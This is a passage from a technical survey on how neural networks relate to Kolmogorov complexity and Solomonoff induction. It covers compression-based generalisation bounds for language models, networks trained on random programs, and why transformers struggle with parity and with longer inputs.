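*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a closer correspondence for one kind of network, but only for the solution with the smallest total weight. The network is a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly, has unlimited working memory and stores each weight with fixed precision. The smallest total weight with which it can compute a function f approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight's position carries information as well as its value. Among n × n possible positions, n non-zero weights can store about n log₂ n bits, although each weight's value stores only a few.

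Many training methods use weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Musat's theorem implies that, with the right strength of decay, the best solution compresses the data about as well as the most probable single program under the universal prior. But Musat's preliminary work suggests that Bayesian learning, which averages over weights, is unlikely to match Bayesian learning from the universal prior if it starts from a common prior such as a bell curve. This supports Bushnaq's doubts even for a network that can run any program.

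### Bounds from the compressed size of a trained network

Bushnaq's bound covers an average over all settings of the weights, but engineers usually train a single network. Some PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a single network, regardless of how it was found. These bounds require a code, fixed before anyone sees the data, that describes each possible model h in L(h) bits. The simplest version also assumes that the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the loss stays within a range of width Δ.

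For a single model chosen in advance, a standard inequality limits the chance that its training loss falls more than g below its expected loss. That chance is at most e^(−2ng²/Δ²). Now allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L(h)). No codeword is the beginning of another, so these probabilities add up to at most δ. Solving for g shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

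expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Suppose a model compresses to 10,000 bits and the training set has 100,000 images. With 99% confidence, its error rate on new images from the same source is at most 18.6 percentage points above its training error rate. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains, a simple explanation is less likely than a complex one to fit by accident.

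*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses 2^(−K(h)) as the prior in such a bound. The size of any compressed version of the model gives an upper limit on K(h), and overestimating K(h) only loosens the bound, so uncomputability is a much smaller problem here than in prediction. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses bounds of this kind to explain why large networks generalise. It recommends combining a flexible class of models with a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and treats Solomonoff induction as the ideal case, with no limit on the number of parameters.

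The simplest version doesn't fit language models, because the words in a document depend on each other. Earlier bounds treated whole documents as independent examples, which left so few examples that only severely compressed models had useful guarantees, and those models wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi and colleagues instead count tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, they compare the loss on the actual next token with the expected loss if the source drew that token again after the same text. Given the earlier text, these differences average to zero whether or not the tokens are independent. The resulting bound covers new continuations of text in the sample, but not new contexts.

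LLaMA2-7B, with its weights compressed to two bits each, has a guaranteed loss of at most 4.28 bits per token. For LLaMA2-70B, which is ten times larger and compressed the same way, the bound is 6.39. Random guessing gives a loss of 14.97. The larger model predicted better in training but has a weaker guarantee because its description is much longer.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reverses this trend. It makes the largest penalty in the bound proportional to the description length per token instead of its square root. In the paper's worked example, a model's expected loss exceeds its training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), while random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats per token.

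In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) then found much shorter descriptions. In their method, a student network generates batches of training text from its own predictions, and a teacher network trained on real text picks the batch that the student learns from. Anyone with the student's initial weights and random seed can regenerate the batches, so the description only has to record the picks. Each pick takes few bits when the teacher's and student's predictions are similar. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of this description without producing it, since finding the picks would take far too long.

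For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes about one bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this makes the largest penalty about 0.4 nats per token. The previous best bounds used four bits per parameter, which makes it 1.5 nats. The guarantees cover models with a billion parameters and improve with model size. For a model with 247 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time, the gap between training and expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.26 nats per character, while random guessing has a loss of 4.56 nats per character.

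Unlike Bushnaq's bound, these figures apply to networks that gradient descent produced, but they cover only fresh data of the same kind. Two models with equal training loss and equal compressed size can get similar guarantees even if they disagree about every indoor picture. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why trained models have such low complexity.

### What optimisers found when a short solution existed

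If short descriptions help networks generalise, one could train a network to minimise description length directly. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that such objectives exist for transformers, with a guarantee similar to that of Kolmogorov complexity. The objective adds the bits needed to describe the weights to the bits needed to describe the labels using the network. As the network's depth and context grow, the smallest achievable total ends up at most a constant number of bits above the smallest that any program can achieve.

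Their proof compiles a universal Turing machine into the weights of a transformer, which reads its program from extra tokens placed before the input. Encoding a program of z bits then takes z bits plus a constant. The network never reads the positions after the program's end, so their weights can stay random and require no bits. This construction avoids the interference that blocked Bushnaq's proof. It also implies something like Bushnaq's converse conjecture for a Bayesian learner with a purpose-built architecture and prior.

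Shaw and colleagues also prove the guarantee for an objective that can be trained with gradient descent. The objective describes the weights with an adjustable mixture of bell curves, so weights that cluster around a few values have a shorter description. The guarantee applies to the minimum of the objective, and they warn that training may not reach it.

They tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits, and the test used strings of 21 to 40 bits. One network started from weights compiled from a simple program for parity, and the others started from random weights. All the networks classified every training string correctly.

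| Starting weights | Training objective | Description of weights | Loss on training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not applicable | 25 bits | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million bits | 240 bits | 60.4% |
| From the compiler | Description length | 870 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the compiled solution, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter, so the failure is in the search. These results came from Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Plain stochastic gradient descent did worse, with a training loss of 158,000 bits and 49.6% accuracy on longer strings.

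A smaller experiment, in which a two-layer network had to copy four bits, suggested a cause. Hand-set weights did this with a total description of 99 bits, while the best run from a random start needed 337. In the random runs, the mixture of bell curves had merged into a single peak, whereas the hand-set weights used several narrow ones. Shaw and colleagues didn't try every way of initialising the mixture, so another starting point or optimiser might succeed. Both tasks are also small and artificial.

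The parity result also shows how much Bayesian learning and gradient descent can differ. A Bayesian learner's loss never exceeds a description length of this type. If the compiled network stays nearly certain on the longer strings, a Bayesian learner with the prior fitted to the compiled weights would therefore lose at most about 870 bits in total, and so make at most about 870 mistakes, however many strings it saw. The network that Adam trained from random weights got about 40% of the longer strings wrong.

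An exact Bayesian learner considers every region of weight space, however hard it is to find. Random guessing would need about 10¹⁵ draws to hit a region that fills one part in 2⁵⁰ of that space, so practical training follows a path of small improvements. This path may miss the low-complexity region, as it did for parity. But it can also do better than the prior alone, as it did on handwritten digits in the experiments by Pakman and colleagues.

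## Networks trained to imitate a universal predictor

On the parity task, training did not find a short solution that the objective strongly favoured. Another approach is to keep the ordinary objective and change the data. A network trained to predict the outputs of many random programs should predict roughly as M does, because the predictor with the lowest expected log loss averages over all the sources its data might have come from.

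### Why minimising log loss leads to a mixture

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review the argument. Each training sequence arises in two steps. A source ν comes up with probability w_ν, and ν then generates the sequence x. The network sees x but not ν. Over both steps, x has probability ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x), which is a mixture of the kind used in the proof of dominance. If the network gives x the probability ρ(x), its loss, averaged over sequences from ξ, is

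E[−log₂ ρ(x)] = E[−log₂ ξ(x)] + E[log₂(ξ(x)/ρ(x))].

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if ρ equals ξ. The predictor with the lowest possible loss is therefore the mixture ξ.

Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, and half from a coin that does so one time in ten. At the start of a sequence, the best prediction gives 1 a probability of 50%. This rises to 82% after a single 1 and 89% after two, because the first coin has become much more likely. A network that predicts this way has learned which coin it faces without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, in which a network adapts to a new task using only the text or data in its input. Its predictions match those of Bayes' rule, but the heavy computation took place during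 training.

The mixture also limits what a prompt can do. Genewein and colleagues explain that a prompt can steer an ideal network to any single source with positive weight in the mixture, but not to a source with zero weight. No prompt will make the two-coin network keep giving 1 a 70% probability, because further flips move its predictions back towards those of one of the two coins in its mixture.

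The argument assumes that the network can represent ξ and that training finds it. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice.

### Random programs as training data

M is not computable, but running a universal machine on coin flips produces samples from it. The toy machine with four modes shows why samples are enough to train a predictor. Among its random outputs that begin with 010, twice as many continue with a 1 as with a 0, and a few stop. If training ignores the positions after an output ends, a network that learns these frequencies predicts a 1 after 010 with probability 2/3, the same probability that Solomonoff's rule gives.

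In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to train networks on data of this kind. They wrote a minimal programming language, BrainPhoque, whose seven instructions move a pointer left or right along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, open or close a loop, and copy the number to the output. The generator picked each instruction at random when the machine needed it and ignored surplus loop brackets, so every program was valid. Each program was limited to 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols, with 17 possible values per symbol.

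With these limits, the ideal predictor is a time-limited version of M in which a program contributes only what it has printed by step 1,000. This version is computable, so by Putnam's argument it fails to learn some computable sequences.

Random programs also rarely print anything without a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues later fitted a simple sampler to the programs that do, which raised their share from about 0.02% to 2.5%. They proved that sampling programs unevenly in this way still produces a universal prior under mild conditions, a result close to Sterkenburg's on biased coins. They trained the reported networks on the original, uniform samples.

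The team trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. One was the LSTM, a widely used design, and two others had a stack or tape as extra memory. The team trained each design in three sizes, and the largest transformer had only six layers. Each network was trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences.

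They first tested the mixture argument on a family of sources for which the exact Bayesian answer is computable. In these sources, the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM, trained on sequences from this family, matched the optimal predictor almost exactly.

For random programs there is no exact answer to compare with, so the team calculated an upper limit on M's loss from the length of the program that produced each sequence, after removing its useless instructions. All the networks did better than this limit, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. But the limit is loose because it ignores every other program with the same output, so the networks may still have been far from M.

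The transformers trained on random programs showed a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. All the networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols. In tests on sequences of 1,024, the transformers' predictions deteriorated quickly after symbol 256, often becoming ten times worse than those of the other networks. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest this may be because these transformers identified each symbol by its absolute position and had not been trained on positions above 256.

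### Letting a second network choose the programs

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, replaced the fixed generator with one that learns. In each round, one transformer writes programs in a language similar to BrainPhoque. A universal machine runs the programs, and a second transformer, the learner, takes one training step on the outputs. Both transformers start from random weights.

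The difficulty is deciding which programs to reward. The researchers first considered rewarding outputs that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can make its output hard to predict by adding random bytes. They settled on scoring each output by how closely the weight change it would cause aligns with the learner's recent weight changes. An output the learner has mastered causes almost no change, and the researchers expected that changes caused by noise would not align with earlier progress.

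The learners had fewer than 25 million parameters and never trained on natural data, although the team used natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. As computation increased, their loss on text, images, speech and melodies fell along a power law. Given enough examples in the context, they also reversed strings and recalled paired items with almost 100% accuracy. When adding two numbers, a learner typically got the four low-order bits right after about four examples and the four high-order bits after about eight.

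Learners trained for comparison on programs from a fixed distribution that favours short programs, as the universal prior does, improved much more slowly and showed little in-context learning. One reason is that the fixed distribution rarely produced useful programs. Among 164 million samples, none printed the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric sequence. The learned generator produced programs for both within 512 rounds, while the fixed distribution would have needed more than 53,000 rounds.

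Both methods drew on the same set of programs and differed only in the weights they gave those programs. The theorems about M hold for any positive weights, but here the weights largely determined what a network could learn with a realistic amount of training. No choice worked best on every kind of data. On text and code, training on artificial grammars designed to resemble the nested structure of language worked better than self-play, but on images, music and speech it worked worse.

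Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by dividing what a predictor learns into facts about a particular world and patterns that recur across many kinds of data. Self-play can supply only the patterns. Because its gains from added computation were comparable to those from training on natural data, they cautiously suggest that such patterns are an important part of what a predictor learns in ordinary training.

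### How badly a near-perfect imitation can fail

Even a well-trained network will not match the mixture exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, by Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng, proves how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds for an approximation. They call a predictor ρ close to ξ if, on average over sequences from ξ, its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most η bits. This excess is the second term in the equation above, so training reduces it.

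Their measure of error is the expected squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, summed over all symbols and all steps. (For binary data this is twice the sum in Solomonoff's theorem, which counted only the probability of a 1.) For a source μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), the exact mixture has a total error of at most 0.69 × K(μ). The close predictor can have an error of order

K(μ) + η × 2^(K(μ)).

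The exponential term appears because a rare source hardly affects the average loss. If μ makes up a share w of the training sequences, an extra η/w bits of loss on μ raises the average by only η.

Li and Teng prove that the term is unavoidable by constructing a predictor that fails after a rare beginning, or prefix:

1. Take a source μ that always prints the same sequence, and a prefix y of that sequence to which the mixture gives a small probability q.
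2. Let ρ copy the mixture everywhere except at N consecutive steps along μ's sequence, starting just after y. At those steps, ρ guesses with a fair coin.
3. A sequence from the mixture reaches any one of these steps with probability at most q, and a coin-flip guess there adds at most one bit of expected loss. The average excess loss is therefore at most qN, so N can be as large as η/q.
4. A sequence from μ reaches all N steps. At each one the true probability of the next bit is 1 and ρ gives 1/2, which adds 1/2 to the squared error.

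The construction matches the upper bound only if the prefix's probability is about as small as the source's weight. Li and Teng give infinitely many sources that meet this condition, each consisting of m ones, a zero, m bits that no short program can print, and then zeros forever.

Let η = 0.01, K(μ) = 30 and q = 2⁻³⁰. Then ρ can guess blindly for about 10.7 million steps (η × 2³⁰). Its squared error is at least 5.4 million, while the exact mixture's is at most 21. Yet when Li and Teng average over all sources by weight, ρ's error exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, or 0.007. The two results are consistent because this source contributes only 5.4 million × 2⁻³⁰, or 0.005, to the average.

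The proof of the average bound uses the fact that ξ's prediction after any given past is the average of the sources' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. The mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any point equals their mean squared distance to their average, plus the squared distance from the average to that point. The average excess error of ρ is therefore exactly its total squared distance from ξ, which is at most η ln 2.

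A further theorem covers cases between these two extremes. Suppose people test the predictor on sources with different weights from those in training, and that no source's weight is more than C times its training weight. The average error then exceeds that of the best mixture for the test weights by at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

The table gives this bound for an exact mixture, where η = 0, and for a predictor with η = 0.01.

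| Sources in the test | C | Exact mixture | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights as in training | 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| A family with 10% of the training weight | 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| A family with 1% of the training weight | 100 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| One source with weight 2⁻³⁰ | 2³⁰ | 21 | 7.5 million |
| Weights from another reference machine, c = 20 | 4²⁰ | 28 | 7.6 billion |

The last row shows the effect of changing the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits, so the unscaled weights 2^(−K) differ by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. Rescaling each set of weights to add up to one can contribute another factor of 2ᶜ. C is therefore at most 4ᶜ, and the bound grows like c + 4ᶜη. For c = 20, 4ᶜ is about 1.1 trillion, so with η = 0.01 bits the term 4ᶜη is about 11 billion. Keeping that term below one would require η to be less than about 10⁻¹²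 bits.

Changing the universal machine adds a term proportional to c to an exact universal predictor's error bound, where c is the number of bits needed to translate between the two machines. For an approximate predictor, the bound depends exponentially on c. A c of 20 bits is small compared with the constants for translating between ordinary programming languages.

These are worst cases over all predictors within η of the mixture, and the theorems don't imply that gradient descent produces such predictors. But the loss barely penalises them. If a network trained on sequences of 256 symbols guessed blindly after a prefix of probability 2⁻³⁰, its average loss would rise by at most 256 × 2⁻³⁰ bits, or about a four-millionth of a bit.

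Adding training data reduces error slowly. Li and Teng prove that the part of the squared error due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If that probability is 2⁻³⁰, the guarantee becomes useful only after about 2⁶⁰ (10¹⁸) sequences. Choosing which data to train on works better than adding more. Raising a neglected family's share of the training weight from 1% to 10% lowers its bound from 8.9 to 3.2, provided the network gets equally close to the new mixture.

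### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Ordinary language models train on human writing instead of random programs, but they also minimise log loss over a huge variety of sources. Several researchers have concluded that they approximate Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025) say so in their title, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. Grau-Moya and colleagues say only that one could see in-context learning as a sign of a rough approximation, and Ebtekar and colleagues think some evidence suggests that frontier systems roughly approximate it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposite.

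Young and Witbrock divide the claim into separate hypotheses. One is that a transformer with fixed weights approximates Solomonoff induction when it reads a context, and another is that gradient descent approximates it during training. They also propose that transformers approximate it better than any other existing method of sequence prediction. These hypotheses need different evidence, and the mixture argument supports only the first.

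In support, Young and Witbrock cite proofs that transformers can emulate any Turing machine. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains small subnetworks that would do well if trained alone. Training might then work like Bayes' rule, giving more influence to the subnetworks that fit the data.

These arguments establish what a network could contain, but the parity experiment showed that training may not find it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. They trained a small transformer to execute random programs step by step in a simple universal language, using a method that keeps the working text short. The transformer then correctly ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles. But it was given each program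 to follow, while a universal predictor has to infer the program from the program's output.

The length failures that Grau-Moya and colleagues found are evidence against the claim. Young and Witbrock also cite experiments by Delétang and colleagues in which transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on tasks that need more. They therefore suggest that a transformer may be closer to a mixture of finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, than to a mixture of all programs. Such a mixture could still have constant regret against each automaton in it, but would have no such guarantee against programs with unlimited memory.

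Large language models also depart measurably from Bayesian prediction. When the order of the data carries no information, as with flips of a coin of unknown bias, a Bayesian predictor cannot expect its forecast to drift in either direction. For example, after seven ones and three zeros, a uniform mixture over biases assigns probability 2/3 to another 1. That probability rises to 9/13 if a 1 comes next and falls to 8/13 if a 0 does, and the average of the two, weighted by the current forecast, is again 2/3. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models, but reply that the theory implies Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. Although the violations then don't contradict the theorem, the theorem alone can't establish how a real model predicts.

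Compression results are also mixed. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that small transformers, unlike large foundation models, generally transferred poorly to kinds of data missing from their training. They also note that the large models, though strong compressors, lose to standard algorithms once the model's size counts as part of the compressed file. A large model's success may therefore depend heavily on what it has stored from its training data, which would make it more like M^q, which has background information, than like M alone.

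A perfectly trained language model would become a mixture over the sources that produced its training text, weighted by how often people write each kind of thing, rather than M. Grau-Moya and colleagues count this as an advantage, because human text suits the tasks people care about and random programs may not. But M's regret bounds carry over only if this mixture gives enough weight to what M covers, and nobody has shown that it does. The evidence supports the narrower claim that networks trained on many sources learn to infer which source they face, sometimes almost optimally. Calling this an approximation of Solomonoff induction adds little without specifying the universal machine and how close the approximation is, since, as Sterkenburg objects, every computable method approximates some universal prior.

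Ebtekar and colleagues raise a difficulty that applies even to training on samples from M itself. The argument from log loss concerns the average over all possible sequences, but a network is trained on a finite number of them. A prefix with probability 2⁻³⁰ has about a 6% chance of appearing in 64 million sequences. If it doesn't appear, two networks can agree on all the training data and continue this prefix in opposite ways. The data alone give no reason to prefer either network, by the same counting as in the no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that universal training data can't fully explain why these networks do well on new inputs, and that researchers should study the bias that networks have before any training.

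The experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues show such a bias. Although their transformers and LSTMs learned from the same random-program generator, the transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, while the LSTMs transferred best to the sources with varying memory and performed best on sequences longer than any in training.

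## Which fitting rule trained networks choose

If trained networks favoured short programs as the universal prior does, we could predict which of several fitting rules a network would learn from the lengths of their programs. Parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is a hard test of this idea. A very short program can compute it by starting with 0 and switching between 0 and 1 at every 1 in the input. Yet the networks that Shaw and colleagues trained from random weights classified 100,000 short strings perfectly and still got about 40% of longer ones wrong.

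### Parity and sensitivity to single bits

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute transformers' difficulty with some functions to how strongly the answer depends on each bit. A function's sensitivity on a given string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length.

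| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority (are most bits 1?) | 1.5 | about 8 |
| Parity | 3 | 100 |

Transformers learn the first two functions well. Their attention mechanism gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. If attention averages 100 bits evenly, flipping one bit changes the result by only about 1/100, so a network that computes parity has to magnify tiny differences. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, can do this, but it also magnifies the effect of small errors in the weights.

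Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable. They consider a transformer that always outputs 1 or −1, and define its sharpness as the average squared change in its output when its weights are changed by a tiny random amount. For long enough inputs of length n, the sharpness is at least about the average sensitivity divided by n, with a correction term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For majority, this ratio falls towards zero as inputs get longer, but for parity it is always 1. A network that answered 0 to everything, halfway between the two correct outputs, would also have an average squared error of 1. So even a very small change to the weights can ruin a parity network's answers on long enough strings.

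Transformers that compute parity exist, but each is surrounded in weight space by networks that compute much less sensitive functions. These transformers occupy little of that space, so they are also rare among networks with random weights. The theorem describes the landscape in which training takes place but doesn't describe how training proceeds. It applies only to very long inputs and to transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string.

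In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. To test which rule a network learns when several fit the data, Hahn and Rofin labelled all 1,024 strings of ten bits at random, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and used it to label the rest. The resulting function was less sensitive on average than the random one, especially when there were fewer training examples. When they trained new transformers on the complete tables of both functions, the minimum was flatter for the function the first network had produced. Transformers therefore tend to learn functions that depend on few individual bits. Parity has a short program, but it is the worst possible choice by that standard because it depends on every bit.

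Some transformers can't fit their training data. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, gave a four-layer transformer 65,536 training examples of eight-bit parity. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, yet accuracy on the training examples ranged from 50% to 59% over five runs. They conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, since a suitable setting of the weights exists. Shaw and colleagues did get transformers to fit parity, as did Hahn and Rofin (who discarded failed runs), so the outcome depends on the set-up. It also depends on the type of network, since recurrent networks fit parity easily and extend it to longer strings.

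### Writing out the steps

A transformer does much better on parity if it writes down the running answer after each bit. For the string 1011, it would write 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new answer depends only on the next input bit and the previous answer, so the sensitivity of each step is at most two for strings of any length. Hahn and Rofin found that with these intermediate answers, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

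Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tested how far such a network can extend the rule. Their transformers did no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training when they answered without writing out steps. When they wrote out steps and had labels to help them keep their place in the input, every run trained on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50. Much larger models show a similar difference. Altabaa and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved most of their tasks at size 128, including parity, when it could reason in writing first. With reasoning switched off, none of the language models they tested solved parity at that size.

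Writing out the steps lets the network repeat a simple operation as often as the input requires, using its own text as memory. In the experiments with small transformers, it also meant that the training data contained every intermediate answer, so the results don't show that a network trained only on final answers would discover the running-parity rule.

### The size of a function's formula

Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), relates what a network can learn to the size of a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is a list of cases joined by "or", where each case is a list of conditions on single bits joined by "and". Its size is the total number of conditions. For example, two-bit parity is "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)", which has size 4.

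The parity of k bits needs k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ conditions. A case that left out a bit would accept strings of both parities, so each case must fix all k bits and accepts only one pattern. Half of the 2ᵏ patterns have an odd number of ones, and each of these needs its own case. Parity of seven bits therefore needs 64 cases with seven conditions each, or 448 conditions, while checking whether all seven bits are 1 needs only seven.

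Mingard studies a two-layer network in which each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron represents one case. The output neuron combines the cases with "or" and can also negate the result. Each non-zero first-layer weight represents one condition, so the setting with the fewest such weights corresponds to the shortest formula.

The networks had seven inputs and trained on up to 96 of the 128 possible strings. The main training method proposed random changes to the weights and tended to keep those that reduced the error. It eventually learned parities of up to four bits, but it never did better than chance on parities of six and seven bits, no matter how much data it had. Adding weight decay, which here penalises non-zero weights, improved the results for parities of up to four bits. In one run on four-bit parity, the network arrived at exactly the shortest formula, which has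 eight cases.

For seven-bit parity, accuracy on new strings fell as the training set grew. This is likely because flipping any bit of a string reverses its parity, so every training example misleads a learner that gives similar strings the same label.

This measure disagrees with the Lempel-Ziv measure from the earlier experiments on random weights. Parity's list of outputs grows by repeatedly adding a copy of itself with every bit flipped (01, 0110, 01101001), so it compresses well, but in Mingard's network no seven-bit function is more complex than parity. Formula size also doesn't fully predict how common a function is among random networks. Functions that output 1 on only a few strings are far more common than parities with formulas of equal size. These networks are tiny, and standard gradient descent can't train them, though a greedy method designed to resemble it gave similar results.

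### Programs for a transformer

DNF formulas suit a two-layer network with a fixed number of inputs. For transformers, which accept inputs of many lengths, Zhou and colleagues use RASP-L, a programming language modelled on the transformer. It is a restricted version of RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each line of a RASP-L program does something that a single transformer layer can do. It may apply the same function at every position or, for each position, combine information from earlier positions selected by their content. Programs have no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

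Zhou and colleagues propose, as a toy model, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. They compare this to Solomonoff induction with RASP-L in place of the universal machine. Their main, more cautious conjecture is that a transformer will probably succeed on longer inputs if a simple RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out shorter programs that would fail on longer inputs.

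| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | near perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Copy a string of different symbols | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copy a string made of two symbols | no | failure |
| Parity | no | chance |
| Addition | no | chance |

Copying a string takes the same one line of code in an ordinary programming language whether or not its symbols repeat. If all the symbols differ, a transformer can search the input for the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows it. If symbols repeat, this search finds several matches, and the network would have to track exact positions instead.

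Zhou and colleagues also tested which of two rules a transformer would learn when both fitted the training data. The input had 20 bits, and the correct answer was 1 only if all of them were 1. Each training string was either all ones or had a single 0 among its first 15 bits. The last five bits were always 1, so checking all 20 bits gave the same answers as checking only the first 15. When the researchers then put the 0 among the last five bits, the transformer answered every string correctly, so it must have learned to check all 20.

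In RASP-L, one line can check all the bits by looking for a 0 anywhere, while checking only the first 15 takes more code. A competing theory, that networks learn the lowest-degree polynomial fitting the data, wrongly predicts that the network will ignore the last five bits. But program length in Python also predicts the right result, since code that checks a whole list is shorter than code that checks its first 15 items. The evidence favouring RASP-L over ordinary languages comes from parity and the copying tasks.

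Other tests changed a task's format to change the length of its program. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. If the last digit is written first, each carry depends only on the step before. With labels to match up the digits, most networks trained on more than 40 digits in this reversed format could add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible carries. Networks using the normal order could do so only after the researchers added many more long carries to the training data. In a third task, finding the most common symbol in a string, adding intermediate steps that need a longer RASP-L program reduced accuracy, as the conjecture predicts.

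Training may fail to find a short program that solves a task. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task is unlikely to be easy to learn just because it has a short RASP program, since large transformers with random weights would tend to mix many computations chaotically.

### Guarantees for longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The learner sees the correct outputs for every input up to length n/2. From the transformers that reproduce these outputs, it picks one with close to the lowest complexity penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers, the precision and size of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions. If a single algorithm of a suitable kind solves the task at every length, the chosen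 transformer is correct on inputs up to length n for all large enough n.

The proof works by elimination. Only finitely many algorithms have a penalty below a given level, and every wrong one fails on some input. Once the training data contain such an input for each of these wrong algorithms, only correct ones are left. Huang and colleagues use a language called C-RASP to identify many of the tasks this guarantee covers. A C-RASP program works by counting the earlier positions that meet a condition.

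The theorem doesn't give a sufficient length for training inputs, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no program can calculate one for C-RASP in general. Such a program would let us decide whether any two C-RASP programs always agree, by comparing them on every input up to the calculated length, and no program can decide that. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) adds that the required length must grow faster than any computable function of the program's size. The idealised learner therefore resembles the limit-computable predictions of M, which reach the right value without any indication of when they have done so.

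Computable bounds do exist for restricted versions. For one fragment of C-RASP, the required length of training inputs grows exponentially with program size. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know of, but describes a paradox. C-RASP can define a version of parity for every number k, so the theory predicts that transformers will eventually generalise on each version. Without a bound on the length of training inputs, no failed experiment would contradict this prediction.

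*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that these results assume a learner that fits the data perfectly while favouring simple models. Gradient descent may do neither, so the results alone do not provide a guarantee for ordinary training.

### The network's effective reference machine

We can call a language the effective reference machine of a network if program length in that language predicts which fitting rule the network will learn. For a transformer that answers in a single pass, the evidence suggests that this language has counting and lookup but no loops. A recurrent network seems to have a different language, in which a short program can update a small memory at each symbol and so compute parity.

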